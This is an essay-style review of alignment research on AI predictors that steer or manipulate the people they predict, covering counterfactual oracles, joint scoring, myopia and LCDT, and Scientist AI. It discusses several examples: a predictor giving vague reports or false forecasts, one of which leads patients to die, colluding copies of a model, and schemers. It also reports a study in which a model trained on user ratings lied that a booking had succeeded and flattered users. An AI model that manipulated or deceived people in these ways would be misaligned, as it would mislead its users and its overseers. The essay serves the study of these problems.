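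A frozen earlier model could provide that help, as in the version of amplification where a finished X_k helps label data for X_(k+1). Hugh reads nothing written by X_(k+1) until its training ends, so X_(k+1) can't affect its own training labels. This is a stronger protection than a stop-gradient. Even if developers trained 1,000 candidates for X_(k+1) and kept the best, no candidate could gain by steering, provided they tested all the candidates on the same transcripts.

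But Hugh still reads X_k's reports, which may be consistently flawed. Suppose developers run the whole process twice, and in one run X_k happens to write vague reports about incoming flights. Its successor predicts Hugh's answer about the connection with a loss of 0.199 nats, while the successor in the other run has a loss of 0.693 nats. If the developers keep the run with the lower loss, they keep the vague reports. Freezing the assistant removes the reward for steering within a generation, but the reward returns when developers choose between runs. They would need to compare the runs another way, such as by showing people both sets of reports and asking which left out something important.

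Freezing also requires a lot of human work. Hugh reacts differently to better reports, so each generation needs fresh human answers. Ten generations with 10,000 labels each, at two hours per label, would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. The 2018 procedure used a less demanding approximation, an average of X's recent versions, but this average still changes as X changes, so X influences its own labels after a delay.

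Developers could instead limit what a subanswer can contain. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This would rule out elaborate persuasion, but one word, "normal", is enough for the vague report. Short answers can also be combined into a longer message. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles that each send five bits, an amount considered safe. Together they can send a ten-bit message, which has 1,024 possible values and may be dangerous. Ten yes-or-no subanswers from one model would also give Hugh one of 1,024 possible combinations.

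A test that Armstrong (2019) suggests for oracles, in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, can mislead when applied to subanswers. The oracle makes one prediction for the case in which people see its output and another for the case in which the output is erased, and the difference shows how manipulative the output could be. Suppose that Hugh, left to himself, would say 95% of the time that an hour is long enough to change planes. A vague report leaves that figure unchanged, while a full report lowers it to 50% because it includes the slow crew and the long walk. The test would flag the full report and pass the vague one because it measures influence, and a good assistant also has a lot of influence.

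### Other predictors and unusual episodes

Erasing one model's answer does little good if people can read another model's answer to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two answers, users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when neither answer has any effect. But if the first oracle predicts that they will ask the second, it will give E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of the second oracle's answer.

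A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that this can happen without anyone re-asking a question. Several groups might each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market, each with its own random draw. When one group's forecast is erased, traders still see the others, so each oracle is trained on outcomes that the other oracles influenced. With two oracles that each have an independent 1% chance of erasure, the second one's forecast is visible in 99% of the episodes that train the first. A single draw that erased all the forecasts at once would solve this. One developer could easily arrange that, but competing firms would have to agree on it.

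A shared draw doesn't address every link between oracles. A comment on *Oracle paper* suggests that an oracle might treat its answer as evidence about what similar oracles have already written, even if its objective covers only the current episode. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but their safety depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it, and how several oracles interact.

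Erased episodes can also be unrepresentative. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, users lose the answer when an episode is erased, so they will want to skip the draw for erasure when a question is urgent. Urgent questions would then never appear in the training data. Christiano's design avoids most of this pressure because the system acts on the prediction immediately and the label can come later.

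Even with a fair draw, the model learns about a world in which nobody has read its answer. That made the published profit forecasts wrong, and it makes some questions impractical. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Learning about such a world is an advantage for warnings, because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes, people who ask about future risks hope to prove the prediction false by acting on it. It is also less of a problem for predicting human deliberation. If developers want to know what Hugh would conclude on his own, the prediction doesn't become less accurate because he reads it afterwards.

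Wei Dai argued in a post that the scoring leaves nothing to exploit if a secure system just compares the output with the label. Alex Turner replied in the comments that an oracle might interfere with the physical machine that computes the loss. Another commenter answered that gradient descent would not train a model to do this. Wei Dai later revised the original claim after concluding that it also matters what the trained model is trying to minimise.

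### Predicting the result of each choice

People often want a forecast so they can decide what to do, and an unread forecast can't help with that. Hudson therefore considers having Hugh ask what would happen if he took each of the available actions, instead of what will happen. The forecast can affect the outcome only through his choice of action, so a forecast that already assumes a particular action has no other way to change the result.

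However, Hugh takes only one action, so he can check only one of the forecasts. Hudson illustrates the consequence with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which translates easily into a choice between two travel routes. Hugh would arrive on time 50% of the time by the first route and 25% of the time by the second. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, he takes the first route, and its expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If it gives the first route only a 20% chance, he takes the second, and its expected score is

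0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The predictor gains 0.131 by sending Hugh on the worse route, where the outcome is easier to predict because he will usually be late. Nobody discovers the false forecast because Hugh never takes the first route.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, removes the reward for steering if the person always takes the action that looks best. With an asymmetric rule, designers would have to decide in advance how good each outcome is, which is hard and one of the main problems in alignment. Hudson discusses two earlier ways around the result. The person can choose at random, giving every action some chance, but must then be willing to take terrible actions occasionally. Or the predictor can choose the action and receive a reward in proportion to how good the outcome is, but someone then has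 to score the outcome.

In Hudson's example, intensive care patients have a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the hospital asks for both figures, a predictor that maximizes its expected score will report 90% without extra care and something above 90% with it. Extra care then looks worse, so the patients don't get it and 90% of them die. The predictor's expected log score is −0.325, compared with −0.500 if it had reported both risks accurately and the patients had received the care. The false forecast therefore raises its expected score by 0.175 nats per patient and leads to 70 more deaths per 100 patients.

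### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and score each one on how far it beats the others:

score of predictor *i* = *s*(*i*'s forecast) − average of *s*(each other predictor's forecast).

Here, *s* is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score, such as the log score, applied to the forecasts for the action the person took. The scores add up to zero. For each action, Hugh believes the most favourable forecast, and he then takes the action that looks best.

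In the two-route example, suppose each predictor gives the first route either its true 50% chance or an understated 20%, and both give the second route its true chance.

| First predictor | Second predictor | Route Hugh takes | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | First | 0 | 0 |
| Understates | Honest | First | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| Understates | Understates | Second | 0 | 0 |

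If only one predictor understates the first route, Hugh believes the other predictor and takes the first route, and the dishonest predictor loses. If both understate it, he takes the second route, but the easier outcome helps them equally, so both score zero. Either could then gain 0.223 by switching to the truth, so the last row is not an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts.

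Overstating fails in a similar way. If both predictors gave the second route a 60% chance, Hugh would take it. If either one switched to the true 25%, Hugh would still believe the higher figure and take the same route, and the predictor that switched would score 0.253.

Hudson proves that this works for any number of actions and outcomes if all the predictors know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the person takes the action they would have chosen with full information, and every forecast for that action is honest. The hospital's patients would get the extra care. If one predictor put their risk with extra care at 95% while its rival reported 20%, the first would lose about 1.9 nats per patient.

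Several further results concern how to use the scheme:

- **Other scores.** Hudson proves that every symmetric rule with this guarantee must have the zero-sum form. Standard training is therefore unlikely to produce the same incentive by accident.
- **Averaging.** With two predictors, the person can average the forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, as long as their preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition that expected-utility maximisers meet.
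- **Actions not taken.** A predictor gains nothing by lying about these, but small lies cost nothing either. If the person chooses at random among several acceptable actions, honesty pays for all of them, and they never have to risk a catastrophic one.
- **Many actions.** The person can split the options into two groups, ask which leads to the better result, and repeat with the better group. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

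### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with higher expected value. To create an incentive to manipulate, Hudson included the forecasts' effect on the decision when computing the gradient, which ordinary supervised training would leave out.

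Without any remedy, the model predicted the result of the chosen action more accurately than any other model, because it pushed the decision maker towards actions with predictable results. Its average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by ensuring that nobody took that action. A developer who checked forecasts only against what actually happened would have preferred this model to the honest ones.

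Hudson tried two forms of joint scoring. In the exact form, the model competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. The other form used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different predictions from the same model. In both forms, accuracy rose for the chosen action and across all actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

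A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. The exact form corrected it about as well as removing the gradient through the decision. The dropout form worked faster and ended with higher accuracy and better results for the decision maker. Its advantage over removing the gradient was statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate predictor gains if the decision maker takes the disputed action, which brings neglected actions back into use.

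The exact form behaves like a stop-gradient, as its derivative shows. Let *D_a* be the chance that the decision maker takes action *a*, and let *s_a* and *s̄_a* be the scores of the model and its frozen copy for that action. The model maximises the sum of *D_a* × (*s_a* − *s̄_a*) over all actions. In the derivative, the change in *D_a* is multiplied by (*s_a* − *s̄_a*), which is zero because the model and its copy make identical predictions, so only the reward for better forecasts remains.

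In gradient training, developers could leave out the gradient through the decision and get much the same protection as from joint scoring. Joint scoring matters more for a model that searches for the prediction with the highest expected score, because there is no gradient to remove. Hudson's theorems cover such a model, but the experiments did not include one.

### From actions to human answers

Hudson's paper is about choosing actions, so applying it to a predictor of human deliberation requires some inference beyond the paper. The natural way to apply it is to treat the report Hugh reads as the action and his final answer as the outcome. Two predictors forecast his answer, given each possible report. Both have a loss of 0.693 nats after the full report and 0.199 nats after the vague one. The difference between their losses is zero either way, so choosing the vague report no longer brings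 any reward on the main question.

Developers still need a way to choose which report Hugh reads. In Hudson's scheme, the person picks the action whose predicted outcome they like best. Hugh can't sensibly pick reports this way, because he would be choosing what to read according to the conclusion he wanted to reach. Developers would need another criterion, such as how well the report matches what Hugh would have written about the incoming flight. With a different criterion, the scheme's guarantee that the person ends up with the best option doesn't carry over.

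The forecasts would also have to specify the exact wording of the report. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about their dishes. The predictor can still influence the order, for instance by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, so that they pick something cheap. Similarly, "a report on the crew" could be confident or hesitant, and Hugh may react differently to each.

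The predictors must also have the same knowledge. If the rival has no relevant knowledge and always puts Hugh's chance of saying yes at 50%, its loss is 0.693 nats whatever he reads. A better predictor then scores 0 after a full report and 0.495 after a vague one, which fully restores the original incentive. If the rival is competent but lacks a particular fact, the better predictor may gain from a report that makes Hugh's answer depend on that fact. Using two copies of one model makes large differences in knowledge less likely, and Hudson's dropout experiment is some evidence that small differences do no harm.

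However, using copies makes collusion more likely. In the two-route example, two predictors that both understate the first route get the same score as two honest ones. The score favors honesty only because one predictor could gain by switching to the truth while the other didn't. If a model takes into account that its copy will answer the same way, it has nothing to gain by switching. The zero-sum score doesn't reward collusion either, so a motive to collude would have to come from elsewhere, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles, which both benefit if users release them.

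Coordination can also help. In the preprint of the joint-scoring paper, Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts of three or more predictors is safe if any group of them can coordinate to raise their own scores, because the others can then work together to expose a false forecast. This doesn't help if all the predictors put a shared outside goal ahead of their scores. Developers could test each copy against a separately trained rival, but the rival would be less likely to have the same information.

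## Can a predictor be built to ignore its own influence?

Counterfactual oversight and joint scoring can both stop training from rewarding a vague report, but they don't determine which goal the model learns, because different goals can produce the same outputs during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The two goals lead to different behaviour only if someone moves the coin.

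*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three families of motives that would do equally well in training. Some models seek whatever training selects for, such as a high score. Others, called schemers, have a goal they can achieve only if training preserves them. The rest have a mix of motives that together happen to produce the same behaviour.

Hugh's predictor might aim to work out what Hugh would write about the incoming flight and output that, or it might aim for the lowest total loss over all the questions it will ever answer. If nothing it writes in training can affect a later question, both aims lead to the same reports and the same loss. Once Hugh reads the reports every day, only the second aim gives the model a reason to make them vague.

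*Myopic training* uses a signal that ignores effects beyond the current output. A model has *myopic cognition* if its own reasoning ignores those effects. Xu and Hubinger draw this distinction in *Open Problems with Myopia* and write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. They also concede that myopic cognition has no precise definition yet. Myopic training is easier to specify. For example, a recent method called MONA trains each action against a human's sense of whether that action is good, as David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses in an interview with Filan (2025). A model trained this way could still plan further ahead.

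Xu and Hubinger want myopic cognition because a myopic imitator would never simplify a plan to make the person carrying it out easier to imitate. The plan and the later imitation are separate outputs, and a myopic imitator optimizes only the current one. It therefore writes the plan a human would have written, however hard the next steps will be to predict.

Myopia does not make the imitation accurate, though. In another of their examples, an imitator sees someone buying paperclips, infers that people generally want to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips. It could do this even if its objective covered only its current output.

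### The button

Xu and Hubinger use a toy environment to test whether an agent is myopic. In each episode, the agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing gives 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode. The agent's reward therefore depends on its own choice and on the choice in the episode before:

| | Pressed last time | Refrained last time |
|---|---|---|
| Presses now | −9 | 1 |
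| Refrains now | −10 | 0 |

Pressing earns one point more than not pressing in either column, so an agent that counts only the current episode should press. Over 100 episodes, always pressing gives a total of −890 points, while never pressing gives 0.

Xu and Hubinger nevertheless want agents that reliably press, because an agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later. A model does the same if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims after release. Hugh's predictor would be refraining if it wrote a worse report today to make him easier to predict tomorrow.

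An agent that cares only about the current episode may still refrain if it uses *superrational* reasoning, which assumes that others who reason the same way will reach the same decision. The agent in the previous episode reasoned the same way. If the current agent presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, which gives −9, and if it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained, which gives 0. Even if the two decisions don't always match, refraining has the higher expected score whenever pressing makes it more than 10 percentage points more likely that the predecessor pressed.

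*Causal decision theory* (CDT) avoids this conclusion because it evaluates an action only by its effects, and no action can change the previous episode. Xu and Hubinger would like a "dumb decision theory" that always defects against copies of itself, never keeps bargains of this kind and is never uncertain about where it is in time. CDT comes close, but they expect a CDT agent to rewrite itself to use a different decision theory, since others do better on many problems.

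Uncertainty about the time causes problems even without superrational reasoning. Suppose that pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and an agent doesn't know its step. If it assigns probability *p* to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10*p*, so it doesn't press when *p* is over 10%. A model that receives only a question may be just as unsure whether it is in training or in use. It might then accept a small loss in one case for a large gain in the other.

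A myopic agent can also have the wrong goal. Xu and Hubinger point out that "do not press the button" is a goal that an agent can pursue one episode at a time. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia alone never shows that a model is safe. They doubt that this matters much in practice, because a goal such as doing well in training seems more complicated than most sensible training objectives.

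### When developers connect the episodes

Developers may have their own reasons to link one episode to the next. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 proposal by Arun, considers a model that optimizes only for rewards it receives soon after answering. Such a model may forecast next week's events very well, but it may answer a question about an event three months away with something that only looks impressive, because appearance was all anyone could reward soon enough in training.

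Arun's remedy is a chain of short forecasts. In August, the model predicts its September prediction of its October forecast for a November election. Each forecast is rewarded a month later for matching the next one, and the October forecast for matching the election result. If the model predicts that its later versions will correct any mistakes, its best strategy at each step is to forecast the election honestly.

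The same method could be used for a person who deliberates for months, but it would be riskier. Arun warns that a model whose forecasts affect the outcome may gain from making self-fulfilling ones, and that the problem may become much harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. A predictor that answers Hugh's subquestions acts between forecasts.

The February 2026 post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* discusses how a model that seeks reward might also respond to rewards from someone other than its developers. Arun mentions an extreme version in which a forecasting model writes what future AI systems would reward if they had taken control. Training would tend to remove this habit when it made forecasts worse, but Arun thinks that training pressure might be too weak.

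### A decision theory that leaves people out

*Lonely CDT*, or LCDT, is an attempt to write myopia into the way an agent makes decisions. Shimi and Hubinger proposed it in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An LCDT agent evaluates its options in four steps:

1. It starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what and labels show which points are decisions by agents.
2. It follows each path from its own decision to any other agent's decision and cuts the last arrow. Its own future decisions count as another agent's.
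3. It fills the gap with a fixed prior over its own action. The other agents respond to what it was likely to do, whatever it actually does.
4. It picks the action with the best expected result in the edited diagram.

Suppose Hugh's predictor is an LCDT agent that chooses a report and a forecast together, with a prior of 80% on the full report and 20% on the vague one. In the edited diagram, Hugh says yes to the connection 59% of the time whichever report he gets. The best forecast is therefore 59%, and the expected loss on the main question is 0.677 nats for both reports. The vague report no longer has its advantage of 0.495 nats, so the agent rejects it if it fits its own target even slightly worse than the full report does.

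Ignoring its influence on Hugh makes the agent's forecast less accurate. Hugh reads the full report and says yes half the time, so the forecast of 59% has a loss of 0.710 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 50%. Making the forecast a separate decision after the report would fix this, because LCDT cuts only the arrows that lead forward from the current decision, and the report would already be in the past.

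One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems is almost a pure case of steering. An agent has to match a human's choices over several rounds, and it knows in advance what the human will choose in every round but the last. If the agent gets every early round wrong, the human will copy it in the last round. Otherwise, the human's last choice is random. Suppose there are two options, three early rounds worth 1 point each, and a last round worth 10. Matching the human in the early rounds earns 8 points on average, while deliberately failing them earns 10. A CDT agent therefore fails on purpose, but an LCDT agent has no reason to, because it treats the human's last choice as fixed.

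The proposal's main use is simulating HCH. To output what HCH would say, an agent needs a model of HCH. A CDT agent that could edit this model would have a reason to steer every simulated Hugh toward the same answer, because that is easy to predict. An LCDT agent has no such reason. It can still learn an accurate model of how people react to it, since it cuts the causal arrows from its actions to people only when it makes a decision.

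However, an LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, because it expects the request to change nothing. If its score depends on how a person reacts to its output, it is indifferent between all outputs. In amplification, helping Hugh think would never be its reason for choosing a report. Its reports could help him only if its target, what Hugh would have written himself, was already helpful.

The method also needs the labels in step 1. If the agent's world model represents Hugh as a large collection of cells, with no part marked as an agent, LCDT cuts nothing and doesn't stop the agent from deceiving him. Shimi and Hubinger hope that world models will contain the concept of an agent anyway, or that a system could learn to apply it as broadly as people do. Even with perfect labels, the agent can make long-term plans that don't rely on influencing anyone's decisions. For example, it could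 start building a factory if its prior made it likely that its future self would continue.

### Burning the kite

Joe Collman raised a more basic objection in the comments on the post. Suppose an LCDT agent is deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. It must assume that its action won't change what the person does next, so it expects the person to keep moving the kite left or right after the kite has burned. Almost any action with real consequences changes what somebody can do later. Collman concluded that an LCDT agent must either believe that it influences nothing or use a model of the world that contradicts itself.

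Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs, replied that the calculation would still produce a score for every action. In the edited model, the person would mime flying a kite. But he agreed that such scores could be strange and the resulting actions ineffective or even dangerous. Hubinger accepted the contradiction and asked what harm it would do, since it arises only when the agent makes decisions and doesn't interfere with learning. Collman suggested that the agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it would assume that its future self would give the same outputs regardless.

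Collman also asked about ways to influence someone without changing their decision. For example, an agent could secretly swap the wiring of two buttons, so that a person presses the same button but gets the other result. Similarly, a predictor could change the form on which Hugh records his answer so that both boxes count as yes. LCDT would not prevent this, because the change affects only what happens after Hugh's decision. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide what it had done, so developers could catch it in training. That helps somewhat, but developers would still have to notice the change.

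The kite problem could also arise inside a simulation of HCH. Suppose an LCDT agent builds the simulation piece by piece and decides what message to pass to the copy of Hugh who is looking into the crew. Because that copy is also an agent, the LCDT agent must assume he will give the same answer whatever the message contains. It therefore could not tell a good simulation from a useless one.

The proposal avoids this problem if the agent's learned world model already contains HCH. The agent can then read off what HCH would say and output it, and since that output affects no simulated Hugh, LCDT has nothing to cut. This works for a single decision about what to output, but is less convincing for a real system that must repeatedly decide how to divide up its computation. Collman remained unsure how the agent could avoid creating agents along the way. Shimi accepted that LCDT has trouble with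 long-term planning when it has to solve a problem directly instead of simulating something that can solve it.

### Could a system just imitate HCH?

Hubinger regards LCDT as a proof of concept more than a design. He has argued that a powerful system could have the sole goal of making its next output match HCH's. Such a system could reason at length about the consequences of a plan, because HCH would. It would do so only to work out what HCH would write, and would not prefer one consequence over another.

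He does not expect ordinary imitation training to produce this reliably. A model that behaves like Hugh in training may have a different goal that happens to produce similar behaviour. Even a system whose goal really was to imitate HCH might try to acquire more computing power to imitate better. Hubinger proposes defining the goal purely in terms of the system's outputs, with a firm boundary between system and world, so that changes to the world do not count as progress. He thinks such systems could be simple enough for training to find, and that they will probably not look much like LCDT, which needs a built-in definition of an agent.

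Critics reply that any danger in far-sighted planning would move into HCH itself. Hubinger agrees that a perfect imitation of something deceptive would be deceptive, but claims that the imitator would add no deception of its own. That would be enough to rule out steering by Hugh's predictor. We don't yet know whether training can produce such an imitator, or whether anyone could confirm that it had.

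### Cutting the path in the world

LCDT changes how an agent thinks about its influence. Developers could instead change what its score depends on. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to check whether a set-up can create an incentive to influence something. It represents the set-up as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows connect the agent's decision D, its utility U and the other variables. In the paper's example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online in order to improve test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence illness.

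The agent has a *control incentive* on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision *d* for which

E[U with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[U].

The comparison changes only X and keeps everything else as it is under the optimal policy. This definition improves on an earlier one, under which a chess program always had an incentive regarding its opponent's immediate resignation, even when the program could not cause it.

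In Hugh's case, if the vague report fits its own target almost as well as the full one, the optimal policy is to send the vague report and forecast yes at 95%, with a loss of 0.199 nats on the main question. If the forecast stayed the same but Hugh answered as he would have after a full report, the loss would rise to 1.524 nats. Because the two losses differ, the predictor has a control incentive on Hugh's answer.

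Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from D through X to U. Without such a path there is no incentive, but even with one, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers. For example, suppose the vague report fits its own target so badly that the full report is optimal. The best forecast is then 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats whatever Hugh says, so there is no incentive even though the diagram hasn't changed.

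Developers can remove the path by scoring the predictor against a fixed model of Hugh. The real Hugh may still read the report, but his reaction no longer affects the score. Xu and Hubinger mention this idea and note that training the model of the supervisor raises its own problems. Hugh's predictor would have at least two.

The first concerns what the fixed model predicts. It might simulate how Hugh reacts to reports, with the predictor scored by its loss on his simulated answer. If so, a vague report makes the simulated Hugh predictable, just as it would the real Hugh. The predictor can then lower its loss by steering the simulation, and the real Hugh reads the same vague report. The score has to depend on something the report can't change, such as what Hugh would have written about the incoming flight himself.

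The other problem is that a fixed model goes out of date, so H', the model of the human in iterated amplification, never stops learning. But this lets reports influence later scores again, because a report can change Hugh's behaviour, which changes H', which changes the scores.

The analysis depends on drawing the diagram's arrows correctly. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that fit the same probabilities, although only one of each pair shows the incentives correctly. So if records showed that Hugh's answers were predictable after vague reports, they would not establish that the vagueness made him predictable, because the predictor might have been vague mainly about easy questions. To find out, developers would have to vary the reports on purpose. The diagram also describes the utility an agent actually pursues, so one drawn from the training score may be wrong about a model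 that learned some other goal.

Holtman compares these remedies by which link they cut in the chain from an agent's output to a human decision. LCDT cuts the last link, but only in the agent's reasoning. Counterfactual oversight can be said to cut the first, because nobody reads the output in the episodes that are scored.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, an intelligent system that would have no goals and could act only by stating probabilities. They argue that to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, ways to act in the world, and *goal-directedness*, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. One part of Scientist AI would produce causal theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability of a given answer to a question.

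Given the theories, each question has a single correct probability. A system that had perfectly optimised its training objective would have to output that probability, so it could not choose a different one for its effect on people. By the same reasoning, Bengio and colleagues do not consider a classifier trained on ordinary log loss goal-directed, but they do see a preference in one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.

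Hugh's predictor has a single correct answer only if the question is worded carefully. The chance that Hugh says yes is 50% if he reads the full report and 95% if he reads the vague one. But if the question is how likely a bank run is, and the public will read the answer, three different forecasts might each come true. The plan includes safeguards against questions with more than one correct answer. To have only one, the bank-run question would need to state which forecast the public has read.

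The argument for safety also assumes perfect optimisation, which no real network achieves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect more computing power to bring the outputs closer to the correct probabilities, and plan to estimate the size of the remaining errors. However, an approximate system can err in different ways, and an argument based on there being a single correct answer doesn't settle whether those errors are harmless or biased in some direction.

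Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of a system that steers. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, and have other software carry out the answers. A much simpler program could steer Hugh. It could get from Scientist AI the probability of each answer after each possible report, then show him the report that made his answer most predictable. Even if Scientist AI reported every probability honestly, the program would still pick the vague report for its effect on him. The researchers propose that another copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers for harm, and they say technical safeguards will not be enough without laws and regulation.

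### Tests on language models

Few studies have tested whether real language models are myopic. In 2022, Murphy and Megan tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT versions, which were tuned to follow instructions. They call a language model myopic if it chooses each word (strictly, each token) only to do well on that word, and non-myopic if it would choose a worse next word to improve the words after it.

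They prompted models to choose at random between option A and option B, where one option contained offensive text and the other a helpful greeting. They looked only at the probabilities of the labels "A" and "B", which are harmless in themselves. Over 1,088 prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models gave clearly higher probability to the label of the helpful option, while all four original models split the probability almost evenly. The InstructGPT models also split it almost evenly on 1,122 control prompts, where both options were offensive or both were helpful.

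At first, Murphy and Megan took this as a sign that the models were looking ahead to the text they would have to write. They later realised that a myopic model could behave the same way if it had learned to avoid labels next to offensive words. The prompts also combined only about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates, so the number of prompts makes the results look more certain than they are. A planned follow-up would check whether the preference grows when the model has to repeat the whole option instead of just its label.

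Murphy and Megan also sketch a test that comes closer to the worry about Hugh. Suppose a word in the training data is followed by ordinary English 9,999 times and once by an odd symbol and a long string of the letter "a". A myopic model would almost always continue in ordinary English. A model that selects outputs to make its later predictions easier might choose the odd symbol, because the text after it is so predictable. They would be surprised if GPT-3 did this, but think strong evidence would be worth having if people start to rely on such models as a safer option.

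*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* suggests giving language models the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, in which an agent plays against its own past and future moves. The post reports no results for language models. Testers could explain the goal in a prompt, but a failure might then depend on the wording. They could instead fine-tune the model on the game with rewards for the current move only. According to the post, a failure after that would be fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. With either method, a model might cooperate because it was imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. A capable model might also recognise the game, since the original paper is probably in that data, and play as the testers hope.

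## Is predicting the human safer than seeking the human's approval?

Developers can also use *approval training*, in which a person rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This uses Hugh's reactions as the reward, which counterfactual oversight and stop-gradients prevent.

### One question, two scores

Suppose Hugh asks whether an hour is long enough to change planes, and the model could give any of these answers:

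| Answer | Chance that Hugh would write it himself | His rating after reading it (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Probably, but the walk between the gates is long | 60% | 7 |
| Yes, because a shuttle train runs between the gates | 1% | 9 |
| Yes, an experienced traveller like you will manage easily | 1% | 9.5 |

The shuttle train exists, but Hugh has never heard of it. A predictor learns from what he writes, so it will usually mention the long walk and almost never the train. Approval training rewards a model for finding the answer about the train, since Hugh likes that answer better than his own, but it rewards flattering him slightly more.

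Approval training uses the REINFORCE update that supervised training of a predictor leaves out, with Hugh's rating in place of the negative loss, so it rewards influencing Hugh by design. A model could learn to flatter Hugh without representing his reactions at all, just because flattering answers scored well. The update treats a higher rating the same way whether it rose because Hugh learned something or because he felt flattered.

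Developers might try to make approval work like prediction by having Hugh write his own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to it. Hubinger doubts this would work, because Hugh still reads the model's answer before rating it, and reading it could change what he counts as close. A prediction loss avoids this problem by measuring the distance between the two answers without using his rating.

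### Answers people can recognise but not write

Advocates of approval training accept the risk because people can often judge an answer they could not have produced. Hugh would never have thought of the train, but he can look it up in a minute.

Imitation also has a flaw, which Christiano describes in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. An exact copy of the user would never do anything the user wouldn't do, which is the appeal of imitation, but a machine with different abilities can't copy a person exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock the pile over just as the person does.

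The person never stacks blocks slowly, so a slow success matches none of the person's behaviour, while a collapse matches 5% of it. By several natural measures of similarity, including the probability that robot and person do the same thing, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Similarly, if Hugh's predictor can reproduce his stock replies but not his careful answers, its best imitation may consist largely of stock replies.

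In response, Christiano suggests returning to maximisation, for example by maximising a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He and Ought later moved from imitative amplification towards a version based on approval. One of his concerns was that the assisted human would become too capable for the model in training to imitate.

Hubinger prefers imitation because we know its limit is HCH. Perfect approval training gives something closer to max-HCH, in which the people in the tree read answers from models that maximise their approval. He thinks it extremely likely that people's approval can be gamed, and he does not consider max-HCH safe if it can.

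The contrast is weaker if the people in HCH search for answers themselves. A copy of Hugh who is stuck could go through millions of possible texts and keep the one he likes best. That text might be correct, or it might only be the most persuasive. Developers could tell the copies not to search this way, but the copies may be unable to solve some hard problems without it.

### What training on reactions has done to language models

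In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones, then started the next round with the updated model.

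They did this in four settings, and the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

- **Booking.** The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The model learned to encourage it.
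- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something risky. Those who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

In the advice setting, the model scored better by changing what the user did between messages. A vague report has a similar effect on Hugh, but there the model gains from a more predictable answer instead of a happier user.

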